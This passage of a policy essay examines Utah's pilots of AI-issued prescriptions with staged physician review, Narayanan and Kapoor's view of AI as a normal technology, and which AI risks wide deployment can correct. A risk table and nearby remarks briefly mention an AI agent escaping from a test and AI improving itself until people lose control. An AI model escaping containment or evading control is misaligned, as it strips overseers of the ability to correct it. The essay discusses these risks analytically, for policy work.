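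Someone who opposes licences for frontier models can accept all of this, because a law on electronic signatures helps people do business, whereas licensing holds a product back. The fourth objection therefore refutes the slogan "deployment instead of regulation" but doesn't show that governments should control models. Some existing rules do block useful products, as Utah found when companies wanted to let AI prescribe medicine.

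### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can relax a state rule for one company and one product, for a limited time, if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the first prescribing pilot needed exceptions to laws on professional licences, the scope of medical practice and remote prescribing.

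In the autumn of 2026, a company called Nolla Health began using AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system uses some clinical information and photographs of the patient's face to choose from a list of approved creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

Physician review of the AI's prescriptions becomes less strict in stages. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription in the first stage, which is limited to 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample every week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different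 schedule for pilots of this kind. Two physicians approve every prescription at first. Reviews after the fact begin only once the physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the system has never missed a case it should have stopped. Later, monthly audits cover at least 10% of prescriptions.

A simple formula shows what the first stages can reveal. If a fault affects a share *p* of patients, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* patients is

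1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of appearing among 100 patients | Chance of appearing among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 patients | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 200 patients | 39% | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 patients | 1% | 5% |

Even if the physicians recognise every fault they see, they will probably miss one that affects one patient in 10,000. That's tolerable for acne cream, because a patient who gets a rash can usually stop using it and recover, but it would be much less tolerable for a drug that could stop someone's heart.

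The sample also has to include enough of each kind of case the product handles. An earlier pilot by Doctronic lets AI renew existing prescriptions. It was due to move to its second stage after physicians had reviewed 250 prescriptions in total, but the state later required 250 within each group of medicines. Suppose there are ten equally common groups, and the AI makes a mistake in 1% of prescriptions in one of them. Under the old rule, physicians would have reviewed about 25 prescriptions from that group, with a 22% chance of seeing at least one mistake. With 250 prescriptions, the chance is 92%.

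Doctronic's pilot also shows that a cautious regulator can face criticism for not being cautious enough. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused a day later because a physician was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it didn't show whether the later stages would be safe. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the AI office.

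Nolla had to accept conditions to be allowed to prescribe. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the two Nolla companies, it can't disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service or sell its users' data. The AI office also requires malpractice insurance or the means to self-insure, and a licensed physician's name on every prescription. The office asks to see the insurance policy and tests the product itself before signing an agreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. After a severe reaction, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and resume physician review of everything.

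Opponents of regulation can reasonably cite Utah, where an old rule blocked a useful product until the state relaxed it. But in its place the state required review, reporting and insurance, and reserved the right to cancel the pilot at any time. Nolla couldn't legally have started without a regulator that had the authority to make these changes.

The pilots have also led to proposed legislation. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft that the AI office published in November for the 2027 legislative session. The draft would sort medical AI by how much the system does before a clinician decides. An assistive system only suggests, a directive system acts first under an approved protocol, and an autonomous system diagnoses or prescribes without meaningful human review. Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones,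 and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, has asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal approval.

A regulator could copy this approach for frontier models by letting a developer test a model in-house, then release it to a few trusted partners, and then to the public. But the first stage in Utah is safe because a prescription has no effect until a physician sends it. A frontier agent with tools can do damage during its first test, so the regulator would also need rules about how the developer isolates that test.

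### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Factories, hospitals and courts have to reorganise before they get much out of a new technology, and a more capable model doesn't remove that work. In September 2025, in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after their essay, they restated their thesis that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Governments therefore have more time and more places to act than they would if the effects came as soon as a model was developed.

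They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to keep working through a shock. They recommend early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, whistleblower protection, more technical experts in government and stronger defences against attack. They also want AI companies to be more transparent.

They oppose policies that try to limit who has powerful AI, such as licences to build models, export controls and bans on publishing model weights. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. If most software relied on two or three models, a flaw in one could affect everything built on it, as worms once spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies had the best models, only their employees could properly study the dangers.

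The argument that AI is becoming too cheap to regulate is weaker for frontier models. Existing abilities get cheaper every year, but the most capable models still need enormous data centres, which a government can find. It could monitor the few developers that use them and leave smaller models alone.

The Knight Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* calls regulation versus diffusion "a false tradeoff". It expects AI to spread slowly and recommends that governments help it along, partly by publishing more government data. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which have the same title, summarize the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." The essay's position is therefore closer to deploying AI and regulating its use than to deploying AI instead of regulating it.

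Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Nobody has the kind of data on AI disasters that insurers have on car accidents, and expert estimates differ enormously. They think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of guesses that reasonable people reject. This is a good argument against trusting any particular estimate, but a government that decides to do nothing is also relying on a guess, which is that the probability is low.

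Most of their critics think AI will become too capable for the comparison with electricity to hold. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can learn to do everything a person can do. If it can, AI might also take over the slow human work of adapting to AI. Some delays would remain. For example, a trial of a five-year cancer treatment takes at least five years, however clever the researchers are.

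*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view that controlling AI requires no breakthroughs "deeply wrong", but says their policy conclusions may be correct for the opposite reason. It argues that if AI is unusually dangerous, the West must not slow its own defences. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to the label itself. Narayanan and Kapoor have admitted that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title in an ideal world.

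The July attacks are a more direct problem for their thesis, because the harm came during development. But the attacks also support their advice about resilience. Hugging Face had its own defences and detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help, whereas a company with weaker defences might not have noticed.

Their emphasis has also shifted. In 2025 they said they rarely discussed AI improving itself because they expected outside obstacles to limit its effects. In July 2026 Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI improving itself might raise the risk of people losing control.

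In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation whose first listed question is how to measure progress towards resilience. The three still think that resilience "must become central" and that alignment is only one defence among several. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Regular tests are sensible because, if a policy depends on AI not yet doing something, policymakers need a way to find out when AI starts doing it.

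### Which risks deployment can handle

Deployment is a good way to correct faults that are frequent, visible and reversible, because frequent faults turn up early, visible ones get reported, and reversible ones leave time for a repair. Utah's AI office considers reversibility when it decides what to allow. The worse a mistake would be and the harder it would be to undo, the less willing the office is to allow the use that could cause it.

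The Knight Institute essay compares transport with social media to show how much the visibility of harm matters. When a car's brakes fail, people can usually trace the crash to the manufacturer, whose reputation suffers at once. When a teenager becomes depressed after years on social media, it's very hard to show that an app caused it. Billions of people have used these apps, but researchers still disagree about the harm.

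Wide use can expose even rare faults that testing misses, but this exposure helps only if each fault is mild. The table applies the three conditions to five risks.

| Risk | Frequent? | Visible? | Reversible? | What deployment can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives an old benefit rate | Yes | Usually | Mostly | Users complain and an official updates the page |
| An AI system chooses the wrong acne cream | Fairly | Yes | Mostly | Physicians and patients catch most mistakes |
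| Software gives sick patients scores that are too low | Yes | No | Partly | Very little until someone compares scores with health |
| An agent escapes from a test | No | Not always | Partly | Companies learn from it if they report it |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | No | Perhaps too late | No | Almost nothing |

The rule that would help may depend on why a risk fails the test. If a harm is hidden, someone needs a duty to measure it. A hospital, for example, could check its software's scores against its patients' health. If failures are rare, companies need to share reports of them, because one company may see too few to notice a pattern. Irreversible harms require precautions. Tests before release help, but they can easily miss a rare fault, so a regulator should also require secure test environments and protection against theft of the model's weights.

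Developers can sometimes make a risk more reversible. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off when something goes wrong, which it can't do once it has published the weights. A model may therefore be safe enough to offer through the company's servers but not safe enough to publish. This partly conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's support for open models, and they accept that openness would make a superintelligent system harder to control.

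They would also object to the last kind of risk in the table, or at least to catastrophes that a misaligned AI causes by itself. They call these speculative, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. They compare them to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements ruled out an impact. But anyone with a good enough telescope can look at an asteroid, whereas the most useful observations of frontier models are inside a few companies, and selling the models to more customers doesn't give outsiders access to those observations.
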